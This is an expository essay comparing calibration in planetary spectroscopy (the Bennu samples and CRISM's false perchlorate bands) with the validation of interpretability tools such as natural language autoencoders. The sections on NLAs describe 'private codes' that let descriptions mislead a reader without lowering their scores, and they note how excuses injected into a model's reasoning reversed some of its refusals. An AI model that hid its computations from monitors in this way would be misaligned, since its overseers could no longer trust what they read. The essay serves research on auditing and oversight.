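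### Natural language autoencoders

The describing half of an NLA is the verbalizer (AV), and the rebuilding half is the reconstructor (AR). For an activation h and its description z, training minimises the average squared distance between h and the reconstructor's estimate,

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where E stands for an average over many activations and descriptions. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

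FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. An FVE of 0.7 means that the reconstruction has removed 70% of the squared error left by guessing the mean.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with copies of the target model. A copy that receives an activation in place of a word initially writes nonsense, so they first train it on examples. To create these, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text cut off at random points and describes the features a language model would need to predict what comes next. The researchers ask Claude what such a model must be "thinking about", wording they concede "leads the witness". They then train the verbalizer to produce each description from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the description. This typically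 gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

Training then continues without examples. At each step:

1. The researchers draw a batch of activations from the target model.
2. The verbalizer writes descriptions of them, partly at random.
3. The reconstructor estimates each activation from its description, and ordinary regression adjusts it to bring the estimates closer.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that led to small errors.

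An additional penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to how it was at the start of training. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes longer. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs that the researchers evaluated. In early experiments without the starting descriptions, some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE went up, so a rising FVE doesn't show that the text is readable or true.

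### Why a false description can score well

Suppose that 70% of the variance of some activations comes from the topic of the text and 30%, independently, from a name mentioned in it. A reconstructor that recovers the topic but ignores the name has an FVE of 0.7, whether the description contains the right name, the wrong name or no name.

A reconstructor could instead treat every name as correct. Its FVE would be 1 when the name is right. When the name is wrong, it would miss the true name's contribution and add an unrelated one, for an average error of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, or an FVE of 0.4. Treating every name as correct is therefore better than ignoring the names only if more than half of them are right. The best policy is to weight the names by their reliability. If most of them are wrong, that weight is small, so the verbalizer raises the FVE only slightly by writing the right name.

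Šekrst and Geld point out that a successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to recover the activation, not that the description is correct. Even the original text contains much of that information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for the open model Qwen3-8B using only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They also found that descriptions lost some useful content during long training while reconstruction kept improving. For instance, descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and how the model might have solved a maths problem.

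Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. The test replaces a single claim in a description with a false alternative and recalculates a similarity score that is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. A claim counts as grounded if replacing it lowers the score by more than a set threshold. A publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B had an average score of 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. Paraphrasing a whole description lowered the score only to 0.75, while hiding its content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor evidently used the general meaning and ignored most of the details.

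The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, a topic known to be in the activation was recovered only 28% of the time. Probes found far less information about specific facts than about the gist in the same activations. Many of the details were probably never in the activations for the verbalizer to report.

### True facts and private codes

Dingeto also built a setting where the right answers were known exactly, using stories made from a template with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto trained small language models on 120,000 of these stories and read an activation after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending. A program could therefore mark every claim right or wrong, and the activation could not contain the last two facts.

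NLAs trained in the standard way confidently filled in all five slots, with average reconstruction scores of 0.71 to 0.86. When a probe could fully recover a fact from the activation, the NLA's output was correct 44% to 96% of the time, depending on the training run. The rate was 15% to 26% for facts that a probe could partly recover, and no better than chance for facts that hadn't appeared yet.

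In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA described her at a market with a mirror, and the reconstruction scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by 0.10 or 0.11, but changing the correct name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01. So the reconstruction relied more on the false words than on the true one.

Dingeto calls such words "co-adapted private codes". The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so a false word can serve as a signal if the reconstructor has learned which activations go with it. Codes appeared in all five standard runs. To check that they were private to the pair, Dingeto used a separately trained reconstructor. For facts the NLA had stated in code, the share of claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor.

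Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden signals in their own NLAs by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against signals in the exact wording. It is weaker evidence against codes like Dingeto's, because a French translation would still say that Mia is at the market. But nobody has shown that such codes are common in NLAs for large models, and Dingeto attributes the errors of the released Qwen NLA mainly to missing information.

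Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule codes out. Suppose we swap "forest" and "market" in the output of a truthful NLA's verbalizer, then add a step to the reconstructor that swaps them back. The rest of the reconstructor receives the same text as before, so every score stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions now learns the wrong place. The same argument works for any consistent relabelling. It shows that descriptions can be false despite a high score, but not how often this happens.

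To measure what a reader learns, Denamganaï took 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each, a language model wrote a true account and several fluent alternatives with one or two claims changed. A judge model then ranked the accounts, and Denamganaï scored it on a scale from 0%, its performance with shuffled evidence, to 100%, a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the NLA's descriptions, and 92% to 100% with the transcripts. Telling one conversation from another was much easier, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen. Private codes don't explain the difference for Qwen, because a reconstructor from another family of NLAs discriminated no worse than the original. The descriptions seem to contain the topic but lack reliable details, as in the example with the 70% and the 30%.

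### Starting descriptions and spectral libraries

The verbalizer learns how to describe activations from Claude's guesses, so the guesses could influence everything it writes later. Denamganaï cites an experiment that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by starting one NLA from ordinary descriptions and another from deliberately false descriptions that were still related to the text. After full training, the two NLAs had almost the same FVE (0.70 and 0.68), but a judge model rated 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims as accurate about the text, compared with 0.7% of the other's. The ordinary NLA's rate had fallen from 21% at the start of training.

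The same experiment included a less harmful change, which added a statement that Carthage must be destroyed to every starting description. Training removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. Descriptions have a length limit, and a statement that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it.

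These results are less serious than the percentages make them look. The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the part of a description about the last word contributes most to reconstruction. An NLA that started from that part alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Some of the similarity in score therefore comes from content that both NLAs got right. The experiment also used a small model and relatively little training text.

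The starting descriptions play a similar role to the spectral library in mineral identification. Both come from outside the measurement and affect the terms in which the answer is expressed. A bad choice of either can go unnoticed because the fit stays good, as it did for the young lunar lavas and for the NLA that started from false descriptions.

The likeness doesn't go much further. An entry in a spectral library is the measured spectrum of a specimen identified by other means, whereas a starting description is a model's guess about an activation, based only on the text. The closest equivalent would be a library whose compilers had labelled each spectrum by reading about where the rock was found. An unmixing program also leaves its library unchanged, but training can change how an NLA describes things, as it did with Carthage.

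Spectroscopists can repeat a fit with different libraries, and interpretability researchers could take a similar precaution by training several NLAs from different starting descriptions and checking which claims recur. If a claim disappeared when the starting descriptions changed, it probably came more from those descriptions than from the activation. Even the claims that recurred could still be false, because the NLAs would have the same training objective.

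### Attempts to reduce confabulation

Several groups have tried to change what training rewards. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) first repeated the standard training on three open models. As reconstruction improved, measured by FVE, the descriptions became more informative but also contained more claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

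Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstructor's single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" is informative because it rules out up and down. But right and left still average to zero, so the best single guess is no better than before, and the description earns no credit under the standard reward.

Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added, then scores how well the reconstructor removes the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" now helps, because it excludes up. Training repeats this at many noise levels. The table compares the two methods. Accuracy is how often a judge who saw only the description correctly answered questions about the text.

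| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | The same, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, standard NLA | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims by 8 to 17 percentage points with almost no loss of accuracy on these questions, but most claims were still unsupported. The new reward is more sensitive to what a description conveys about the activation, but it doesn't check whether the claims are true, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording.

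In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to rebuild the source text from one activation instead of producing a free description. A separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text. Their method, AVPO, starts with ordinary supervised training. The researchers then generate eight candidate texts for each activation, score them on the gist, the details, and the overlap of names and numbers with the original, and train the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AVPO's gist score was 0.625, compared with 0.454 for the best earlier method, a gain of 17.1 points. The largest gain on details was 9.3 points.

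The rebuilt texts also became repetitive. In the version with the best gist score for Llama, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 37%. A more basic limitation is that AVPO rewards recovering the text's content, while an auditor normally has the text already and wants to know how the model interpreted it.

After 500 steps of training, Bazzani and Mossing added 50 more that rewarded truth directly. In these steps, a judge model compared each description with the text, rewarding specific correct claims and penalising false ones. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate. The NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, but its other scores held up.

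Applying the same kind of supervision throughout training worked less well, because the descriptions became vague. For a passage about a Korean-language event that mentions Cornell, the standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA with supervision throughout produced "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is safer but much less informative. Even the brief version doesn't supervise claims about the model's inner state, where an auditor would most want help. The judge can't check those claims, so it is instructed not to reward or penalize them. Greater accuracy about the text may or may not extend to them.

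Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the tool. During training, simple linear predictors push the model to store chosen facts in a form that a probe can read. In the invented stories, descriptions from new NLAs then included the correct facts almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text, the share of correct words in the descriptions rose from about 6% to about 45%. A separate probe was more reliable than the descriptions. It scored a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it.

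Planetary spectroscopy has no counterpart to this, since nobody can rearrange an asteroid's minerals to make its spectrum easier to read. RECAP protects only the facts the developer chose in advance. When Dingeto continued training the model without the predictors, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps.

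## Testing the instrument on known material

Researchers can test an instrument long before anyone has ground truth about its target. They can apply it to a case where they know the effect is present (a positive control) to see whether it detects the effect, and to a case where they know the effect is absent (a negative control) to see whether it gives a false positive. Planetary scientists routinely do both, and several recent papers urge interpretability researchers to do the same.

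### Reference light

In a laboratory, spectroscopists measure reflectance by comparing the light from a sample with the light from a bright plate of known reflectance. A spectrometer in space has no such plate beside its target, so its builders first record how it responds to sources of known brightness. *In-Flight Calibration and Performance of the OSIRIS-REx Visible and IR Spectrometer (OVIRS)* (2018) describes how the team did this in a vacuum chamber. They used a blackbody for the longer infrared wavelengths and an integrating sphere, a hollow ball that spreads lamplight evenly, for the shorter wavelengths. The optical fibres that fed the sphere had hydroxyl absorption bands. If the team had assumed the light was featureless, those bands would have left a trace in every later spectrum.

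When the spacecraft flew past Earth in September 2017, the team compared OVIRS spectra of clear ocean with measurements that Earth-observing satellites had made at nearly the same time. *Derivation of the final OSIRIS-REx OVIRS in-flight radiometric calibration* (Simon, Reuter and Lauretta, 2021) reports that the comparison changed the calibration by 20% to 50% at wavelengths below 2 micrometres and removed the fibres' bands. The onboard lamps had not revealed the error because they showed only that the instrument's response had stayed constant to within 1% since the ground tests, not that it was accurate.

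Earth was too dim between 2 and 2.5 micrometres to calibrate the instrument there, so the team used Bennu itself. As the spacecraft approached in 2018, they adjusted the calibration near 2.5 micrometres by 30% to 50% to make the asteroid's spectrum smooth. This assumes that Bennu has no real feature at those wavelengths, since the adjustment would remove it along with the error. Bennu also filled only 40% of the field of view then, and jumps appeared in the spectrum once it filled the view. For the final calibration, the team subtracted stray infrared light at an earlier step, checked that the correction varied smoothly within each filter, and tested it on the Earth data and on Bennu under different lighting. OVIRS could then detect bands less than 1% deep. False features remain in some spectra, mostly from times when the instrument was warm or Bennu did not fill its view.

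Returned samples can serve as a standard too. Japan's Hayabusa2 mapped the asteroid Ryugu with a near-infrared spectrometer, NIRS3, and brought samples to Earth in December 2020. The original calibration relied on a blackbody on the ground and a lamp on board. Observations of the Moon agreed to within 15% with a model from an earlier lunar orbiter, according to Kitazato, Iwata and colleagues (2026) in *Software Interface Specification for the Hayabusa2 NIRS3 Products*. In *Calibration of the Hayabusa2 near-infrared spectrometer using laboratory spectra of Ryugu samples*, Kitazato, Abe and colleagues (2025) compared the average NIRS3 spectrum of Ryugu's equatorial region with laboratory spectra of three samples. The NIRS3 reflectances were about 10% lower, perhaps partly because of the sapphire dish that held the samples, but the hydroxyl band at 2.72 micrometres matched well in strength and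 shape. Kitazato, Abe and colleagues recalibrated NIRS3 to the samples, and the updated map showed the band growing stronger towards the poles.

Wargnier, Tatsumi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration update of the NIRS3 spectrometer and global near-infrared photometric properties*, went back to the Moon observations instead and found that NIRS3 read about 8% low. This supports the sample-based result, because the Moon and the samples are independent standards. They also found that readings became about 5% brighter after the spacecraft's first touchdown and about 10% brighter after its second, probably because of dust on the instrument.

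Recalibrating to samples assumes the samples look like the surface. Onuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Surface Modifications of a Space-weathered Ryugu Sample and the Reflectance Spectral Response*, write that Ryugu's hydroxyl band is only about half as deep in orbital spectra as in the samples, which conflicts with the good match Kitazato's team reported. If the surface does differ that much, forcing the orbital spectra to agree with the samples would erase a real difference. One correction factor per wavelength can't by itself create differences between regions, so the trend towards the poles depends less on this assumption than the band's absolute depth does.

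### False minerals on Mars

Even when the detector works, the software that cleans its data can add something that looks like a mineral. CRISM, a spectrometer on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, began mapping Martian minerals in 2006. In *Challenges in the Search for Perchlorate and Other Hydrated Minerals*, Leask, Ehlmann and colleagues (2018) first thought they had found a new water-bearing mineral in tiny patches across the planet. Its spectrum had bands at 1.9 and 2.1 micrometres, much like those of perchlorates. These salts can keep water liquid down to about −69 °C, so earlier reports of perchlorate in dark streaks on Martian slopes had suggested that brine flows there today.

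The patches appeared in places such as active sand dunes and seasonal carbon dioxide frost, which served as negative controls because a mineral deposit there made no sense. Images taken during a global dust storm lacked the bands, but that result was ambiguous because well-mixed dust should contain no concentrated mineral and also hid the sharp brightness contrasts that turned out to cause the false bands.

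Leask and colleagues settled the matter by looking at the data from before the cleaning step, a filter that engineers had added to remove spikes. Some of CRISM's detector elements respond slowly when the view crosses from bright to dark ground, which leaves a spike one to three wavelength channels wide. Near the strong carbon dioxide bands of the Martian atmosphere, the filter blended the spike with the real atmospheric absorption and spread the result over about 20 channels. The resulting feature had the width, depth and gentle shoulders of a mineral band. The team checked every suspect pixel in a representative subset of images, and in the unfiltered data each one had spikes but no mineral band.

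The false bands occurred in 317 of the 344 images examined, but in fewer than 0.05% of the pixels, so they would hardly have affected a measure of average performance. But someone searching for a rare mineral picks out exactly those pixels. An auditor who searches thousands of readouts for a rare sign of deception runs the same risk, because most of the hits can be false even when the error rate is very small.

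Most earlier detections held up. The false patches never covered more than 12 adjoining pixels, whereas deposits of kieserite, a magnesium sulfate, span hundreds. All three published detections of alunite, another sulfate, and most of those of serpentine also held up, but none of the perchlorate detections did. The Phoenix lander measured about half a percent perchlorate in Martian soil, but it is detectable from orbit only above about 5%. Leask and colleagues recommend confirming any small detection in the unfiltered data and in a second image, and looking for the broad band near 3 micrometres that water in a mineral should also produce.

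### A blind test before Bennu

Checking an instrument does not check the people and software that interpret its data. Before OSIRIS-REx reached Bennu, one group on the science team prepared samples of known composition and another group tried to identify them from spectra alone. *What We Need to Know Before Analyzing Asteroid Bennu* (Connolly, Keller and Lauretta) describes this two-year exercise. The first group prepared ten mineral mixtures and seven meteorite samples, and laboratories in Winnipeg and Oxford measured their spectra. The second group processed the spectra with the mission's own software and submitted a report before learning the true compositions.

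In *Lessons Learned from Preparing OSIRIS-REx Spectral Analog Samples for Bennu*, Schrader, McCoy and colleagues explain that the mixtures imitated a progression from dry meteorites to ones thoroughly altered by water. To imitate meteorites' organic matter, the team heated sugar with water until it became a black polymer.

The analysts could usually tell water-bearing samples from dry ones in both wavelength ranges. In the visible and near-infrared, they missed plagioclase, iron-nickel metal, iron sulfide and magnetite, which lack strong bands there. In the thermal infrared, they consistently found olivine and clay-like minerals when these made up a large part of a mixture, but missed pyroxene and plagioclase at 10% by weight. They also missed the clay-like minerals in two meteorites of a type rich in them.

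The mission required detection of minor ingredients at the 5% level. Connolly and colleagues call the near-infrared results at this level mixed and the thermal infrared results unreliable. In the mixtures, the analysts correctly identified organic matter at 5%, with only two false positives, both at trace level. But they detected no organic matter in any of the meteorites. A test on the mixtures alone would have made the method look much better than it was on natural material.

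*Spectral characterization of analog samples in anticipation of OSIRIS-REx's arrival at Bennu* (2018) attributes the spectral differences between the mixtures and the meteorites to how the ingredients are arranged, to minerals that the mixtures lacked, and to overall brightness. Some of these causes were hard to avoid. Meteorites contain iron-rich clay-like minerals that are rare on Earth, where the usual varieties are rich in magnesium. Large grains in a meteorite are usually clusters of several minerals, while each grain in the mixtures was a single mineral. Thermal measurements need about 4 grams of material. That is roughly 2,300 grains if they are a millimetre across but only two if they are a centimetre across, so a coarse mixture could not have been representative.

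The exercise led to seven recommendations, including a spectral library built for the mission. The result also gave the team reason to distrust claims about minor ingredients but trust the broad division into water-bearing and dry. That division held at Bennu, where Hamilton and colleagues later found that most of the orbital reading of the surface composition was accurate.

### Faults that look like findings

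Interpretability tools can fail without warning, as CRISM's filter did. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) lists six faults from a research programme on how language models decide to refuse requests. Each fault produced a plausible number and no error message.

One of them arose from asking whether a model's decision to refuse draws on the same directions as its representation of moral content. The programme had derived three directions from activations on moral texts. Together they span a small subspace, and a direction d of length 1 gets the score

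s = ‖P d‖,

where P d is the part of d that lies inside the subspace. The score is 1 if d lies wholly inside and 0 if it is at right angles to it. A low score for the refusal direction would suggest that refusal and moral content are separate.

Reblitz-Richardson took the measurement in OLMo-3-7B, an open model, at the last formatting token before the reply, where the refusal decision takes shape. To see what counts as low, Reblitz-Richardson scored random directions with the same statistical spread as the activations, and 95% of them fell below 0.557. The positive control left out each known moral direction in turn and scored it against the subspace defined by the others. These directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47. Since the method didn't distinguish known moral directions from random ones, a low score for refusal would have been uninformative.

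The cause was a lack of room. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of activations effectively uses:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th independent direction. If N directions have equal variance, PR is N, and if a single direction has all of it, PR is 1. At this token PR was 14.7. A random direction in N dimensions typically has a score of about √(3/N) on a three-dimensional subspace, which is 0.45 for N = 14.7. At tokens within the request, where PR was at least 40, the same formula gives 0.27 or less, which leaves more room for a real moral direction to stand out.

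A low participation ratio is only a warning, and the positive control is a better guide to whether the test can work. GPT-OSS-20B also had a low ratio at its decision token, but its known moral directions scored 0.53 against a random level of 0.48, so the test could still work there.

The table lists the other five faults. Engaging a refusal means adding harmful content to the model's activations or reasoning, and disengaging it means removing or excusing that content.

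| Plausible result | Source of the trouble | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| One entry in Llama's activations has 32% of the variance and seems to spoil every measurement | The figure came from tokens in the request | Measurements at the decision token were sound |
| On Qwen, no direction stands out from random ones | One entry has 59% of the variance, so random directions score up to 0.92 | Rescaling each entry gave the test some power again |
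| The contributions of OLMo's parts to refusal add up to 3.05 times the true total | The calculation skipped a normalisation step | The ratio became 0.9999 |
| Reasoning can engage GPT-OSS's refusals but never disengage them | The harmful requests started at the maximum refusal rate | Stronger excuses reversed 6 of 10 refusals |
| Llama's refusals are much easier to engage than to disengage (+0.82 on an asymmetry scale) | The measurement came after the model had committed itself | The figure fell to −0.28 at an earlier layer |

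Reblitz-Richardson proposes four remedies. The first is to place every measurement on a scale that includes random directions and positive controls, as in the OLMo example. Another is to check an erratic result against a second outcome that the same intervention should change. When the programme swapped activations between harmful and harmless versions of a request, Llama's refusals changed erratically, but its moral judgements shifted consistently, which showed that the swap worked. The refusals were erratic because Llama already refused at least 83% of those requests, so its refusal rate had little room to change.

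Researchers should also calculate in advance how small an effect an experiment could detect. The programme dropped a planned rerun on Llama's refusals because saved data showed that no feasible number of extra examples would have produced a clear answer. Finally, researchers should state where they measured relative to the layer at which the model's response becomes fixed. This happens at an earlier layer in Llama than in OLMo, so comparing them at the same late layer is misleading.

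These remedies come from one programme, and each fault appeared in only one or two of its four models. The general advice is still sound, because a positive control is worth running even if these faults are rare.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights is a good negative control for interpretability tools because it has learned nothing. If a tool finds features in it that are as impressive as those in a trained network, the features may reflect the text or the network's design. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. They had a language model label the features and tested how well the labels predicted the features'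 activity.

The labels for random networks often predicted about as well as those for trained ones, particularly in the larger models. In a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced the numbers representing each token with fresh noise every time it appeared. The scores fell to near chance, so the original labels must have captured something real. They probably worked because a random network still passes on which word it received, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to label.

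The features did differ in kind. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues argue that one cannot tell from an average labelling score whether the features are learned. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

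Other scores distinguish trained networks from random ones better. *SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs on trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The SAEs on the trained model did clearly better on most tests that use labelled concepts, but only slightly better on automatic labelling. One test favoured the random network, but that comparison is hard to interpret because even simple probes start from a much lower accuracy on that network.

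Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of the three recovered only 3. The fourth type recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth type recovered only 43% and the others 7% to 9%.

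Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs trained on real activations with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying concepts from single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model. Each direction's cosine similarity with its starting value could fall as low as 0.8, so training could still supply up to 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.8²). With fully fixed random directions, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and another type's editing score fell to about 0.6. Training therefore improves the directions, but a labelling score of 0.9 is weak evidence for them because a largely random set scores 0.87.

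### Saying in advance what would refute a claim

Random weights remove everything a model has learned, which makes them a blunt control for a claim about one particular variable. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a control that removes only the identity of that variable and keeps the rest of the procedure as similar as possible. If Δ(I_C) is the effect of an intervention meant to act through variable C, and Δ(I₀) is the effect of the matched control, the evidence for the claim is the difference:

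specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀).

The test case was a multiple-choice question with a sentence added to say that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. In three models the sentence made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common, yet their explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation that produces the explanation nevertheless uses the cue. Researchers usually offer three kinds of evidence for such a claim, and each has a result that would count against it:

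- Changing a few components of the network removes most of an effect. The claim fails if other components of similar general importance do as much.
- Copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage changes the output. The claim fails if activations from a run with a different cue change it by the same amount.
- A direction in the activations predicts the cue, and altering it changes the output. The claim fails if a direction fitted to shuffled labels works equally well.

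The last control, which used shuffled cue labels, mattered most. In one model, a direction predicted the cue very accurately (R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect), and altering it had a larger effect than altering a matched random direction in all three repetitions. This would usually count as a positive result, but altering a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. Most of the effect therefore had nothing to do with which cue the model had seen, and Eftekharizadeh did not accept the remainder as sufficient evidence.

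If a control of this kind fails, the study has not established that the model uses the cue, though the model might still use it through another route that the intervention didn't touch. Passing the control doesn't prove that the model uses the cue either. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts, which might explain the difference. Eftekharizadeh also fixed the estimators, layers and decision rules before looking at the final test data, because someone who keeps trying layers until one works will eventually find one.

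Researchers could apply a comparable control to a readout in words. If an NLA produces phrases expressing suspicion during a safety test, they could run it on prompts with the same subject, length and format but without whatever makes the test look artificial. If such phrases appeared just as often with those prompts, that would be evidence against the claim that they reflect awareness of a test.

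### What a passed calibration leaves unproved

An instrument that passes calibration measures accurately, but analysts may still misidentify the material it measured, and a method that works on test samples may fail on others. Analysts misread the Moon's young lavas even though the spectral bands were recorded accurately, and their success with organic matter in the Bennu mixtures did not carry over to the meteorites.

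Transfer is probably harder for language models because the known cases are mostly things a researcher can read in the prompt, such as a harmful request or an expert's supposed opinion, rather than unwritten suspicions or aims. Model organisms come closer to the latter, but planting a behaviour may leave a simpler trace than ordinary training does.

A record of caught faults also doesn't show how many went unnoticed. Reblitz-Richardson has no estimate of that number, and describes an error in an earlier paper from the same programme. That paper reported a ratio of between 7 and 15 between late and early layers on a measure of fragility. Much of the gap came from differences in the scale of activations across layers, and correcting for scale reduced the ratio to about 2. The written checks missed the error, and someone found it after publication while rereading the records afresh.

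## What the Bennu samples confirmed and corrected

Calibration and blind tests showed the OSIRIS-REx team how well its methods worked on known material. The returned sample let the team check its reading of Bennu itself. The team had already published its predictions, so nobody could adjust them to fit the result. *VNIR-TIR spectroscopy of (101955) Bennu* (Hamilton, Simon and colleagues, 2020) predicted that the sample would be mostly phyllosilicates (clay-like minerals), with magnetite (an iron oxide), carbonates and organic compounds. *The Mineralogy and Organic Composition of Bennu* (Hamilton, Simon and colleagues, 2021) added that the sample might contain sulfides, which are hard to detect remotely.

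The team issued the *OSIRIS-REx Sample Analysis Plan* (2023) a month before the capsule landed. Its first hypothesis is that remote sensing had accurately characterised Bennu's minerals, chemistry and physical properties, and it includes specific figures, such as more than 1% organic carbon by weight. *Asteroid (101955) Bennu in the Laboratory* (Lauretta, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed description of the sample, and Hamilton and colleagues (2026) later compared the laboratory results with the spacecraft's spectra. The table compares the predictions with the findings. Percentages are by volume, except for carbon.

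| Material | Prediction | Basis of the prediction | Finding in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phyllosilicates | More than 80% | Bands in both wavelength ranges | About 80% or more |
| Anhydrous silicates | Less than 10% | Comparison with meteorite spectra | Less than 4% |
| Magnetite | Present | Bands in both wavelength ranges | About 3–5% |
| Carbonate | Present, mainly dolomite | Near-infrared bands | At most about 3–4%, mainly dolomite |
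| Organic compounds | Present, with over 1% organic carbon by weight | Near-infrared bands | 4.5–4.7% carbon by weight, about nine-tenths of it organic |
| Sulfides | Probably present | Similar meteorites contain them | Present, about 10% in an early measurement |

### How demanding the predictions were

A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a method if it could easily have failed. The predicted limit on anhydrous silicates (those without water or hydroxyl, such as olivine and pyroxene) was fairly demanding. In the slides for their 2021 talk, Hamilton and colleagues report comparing Bennu's thermal spectrum with more than 100 spectra of 90 meteorites. Bennu's spectrum has a peak at 18.9 micrometres. In the meteorites, the peak stays at that position only if phyllosilicates make up at least about 90% of the silicates. In the Murchison meteorite they make up 76%, and olivine and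 pyroxene bands appear in the spectrum, so a sample like Murchison would have refuted the prediction.

This limit applied to the silicates alone, although later papers give it as a share of the whole rock. Lauretta and colleagues (2024) used X-ray diffraction on more than 80 milligrams of dust that had escaped from the sampling head. They found roughly 80% phyllosilicates, 10% sulfides, 5% magnetite, 3% carbonate and 2% olivine. Olivine therefore makes up 2/(80 + 2), or 2.4%, of the silicates, so the sample meets the limit under either definition.

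Other successes depended heavily on one correct judgement, that Bennu resembles the carbonaceous meteorites most altered by water. One group of these, the CI meteorites, contains 81–84% phyllosilicates, 6–10% magnetite, 4–7% sulfides and less than 3% carbonate. Anyone who had recognised the resemblance could have predicted most of the table from a description of those meteorites, and the sulfide prediction had no other basis. The table's six rows are therefore not independent confirmations of remote spectroscopy.

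Remote spectra left it unclear which meteorite group Bennu most resembled. In 2020, Hamilton and colleagues noted that the position of Bennu's hydroxyl band matched CM2 meteorites, which are generally less altered than the CI group. Their 2021 abstract allowed for either group. The sample's spectra were closest to those of CI meteorites and two other strongly altered meteorites, Tagish Lake and Tarda. Cloutis, Applin and colleagues (2026), in *Reflectance spectroscopy (250–2500 nm) of an aggregate sample from asteroid (101955) Bennu*, also found the best match in the CI group. The band position had indicated the meteorite type less reliably than the thermal spectrum had indicated the amounts of minerals.

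A few predictions are harder to judge. The plan named three kinds of carbonate: calcite, a range from dolomite to breunnerite, and magnesite. Lauretta and colleagues list calcite, dolomite and breunnerite but not magnesite. The 2021 abstract also reported features of goethite, another iron oxide, which their summary of the sample's minerals doesn't name. That summary ends with unspecified trace minerals, so a mineral it doesn't name could still be in the sample.

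The team had also identified pyroxene in six boulders, 1.5 to 3.9 metres across, that probably came from the asteroid Vesta. They thought the sample might contain fragments of such material, but by 2024 nobody had found conclusive evidence of any. A small sample from one place could easily contain none, so this hardly counts against the identification of the boulders.

The plan was less accurate in expecting material physically unlike known meteorites. That expectation was based on dark boulders that seemed to be about half empty space. The lightest type of stone in the sample has an average density of 1.55 grams per cubic centimetre, close to the 1.57 of the CI meteorite Orgueil.

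### Three kinds of disagreement

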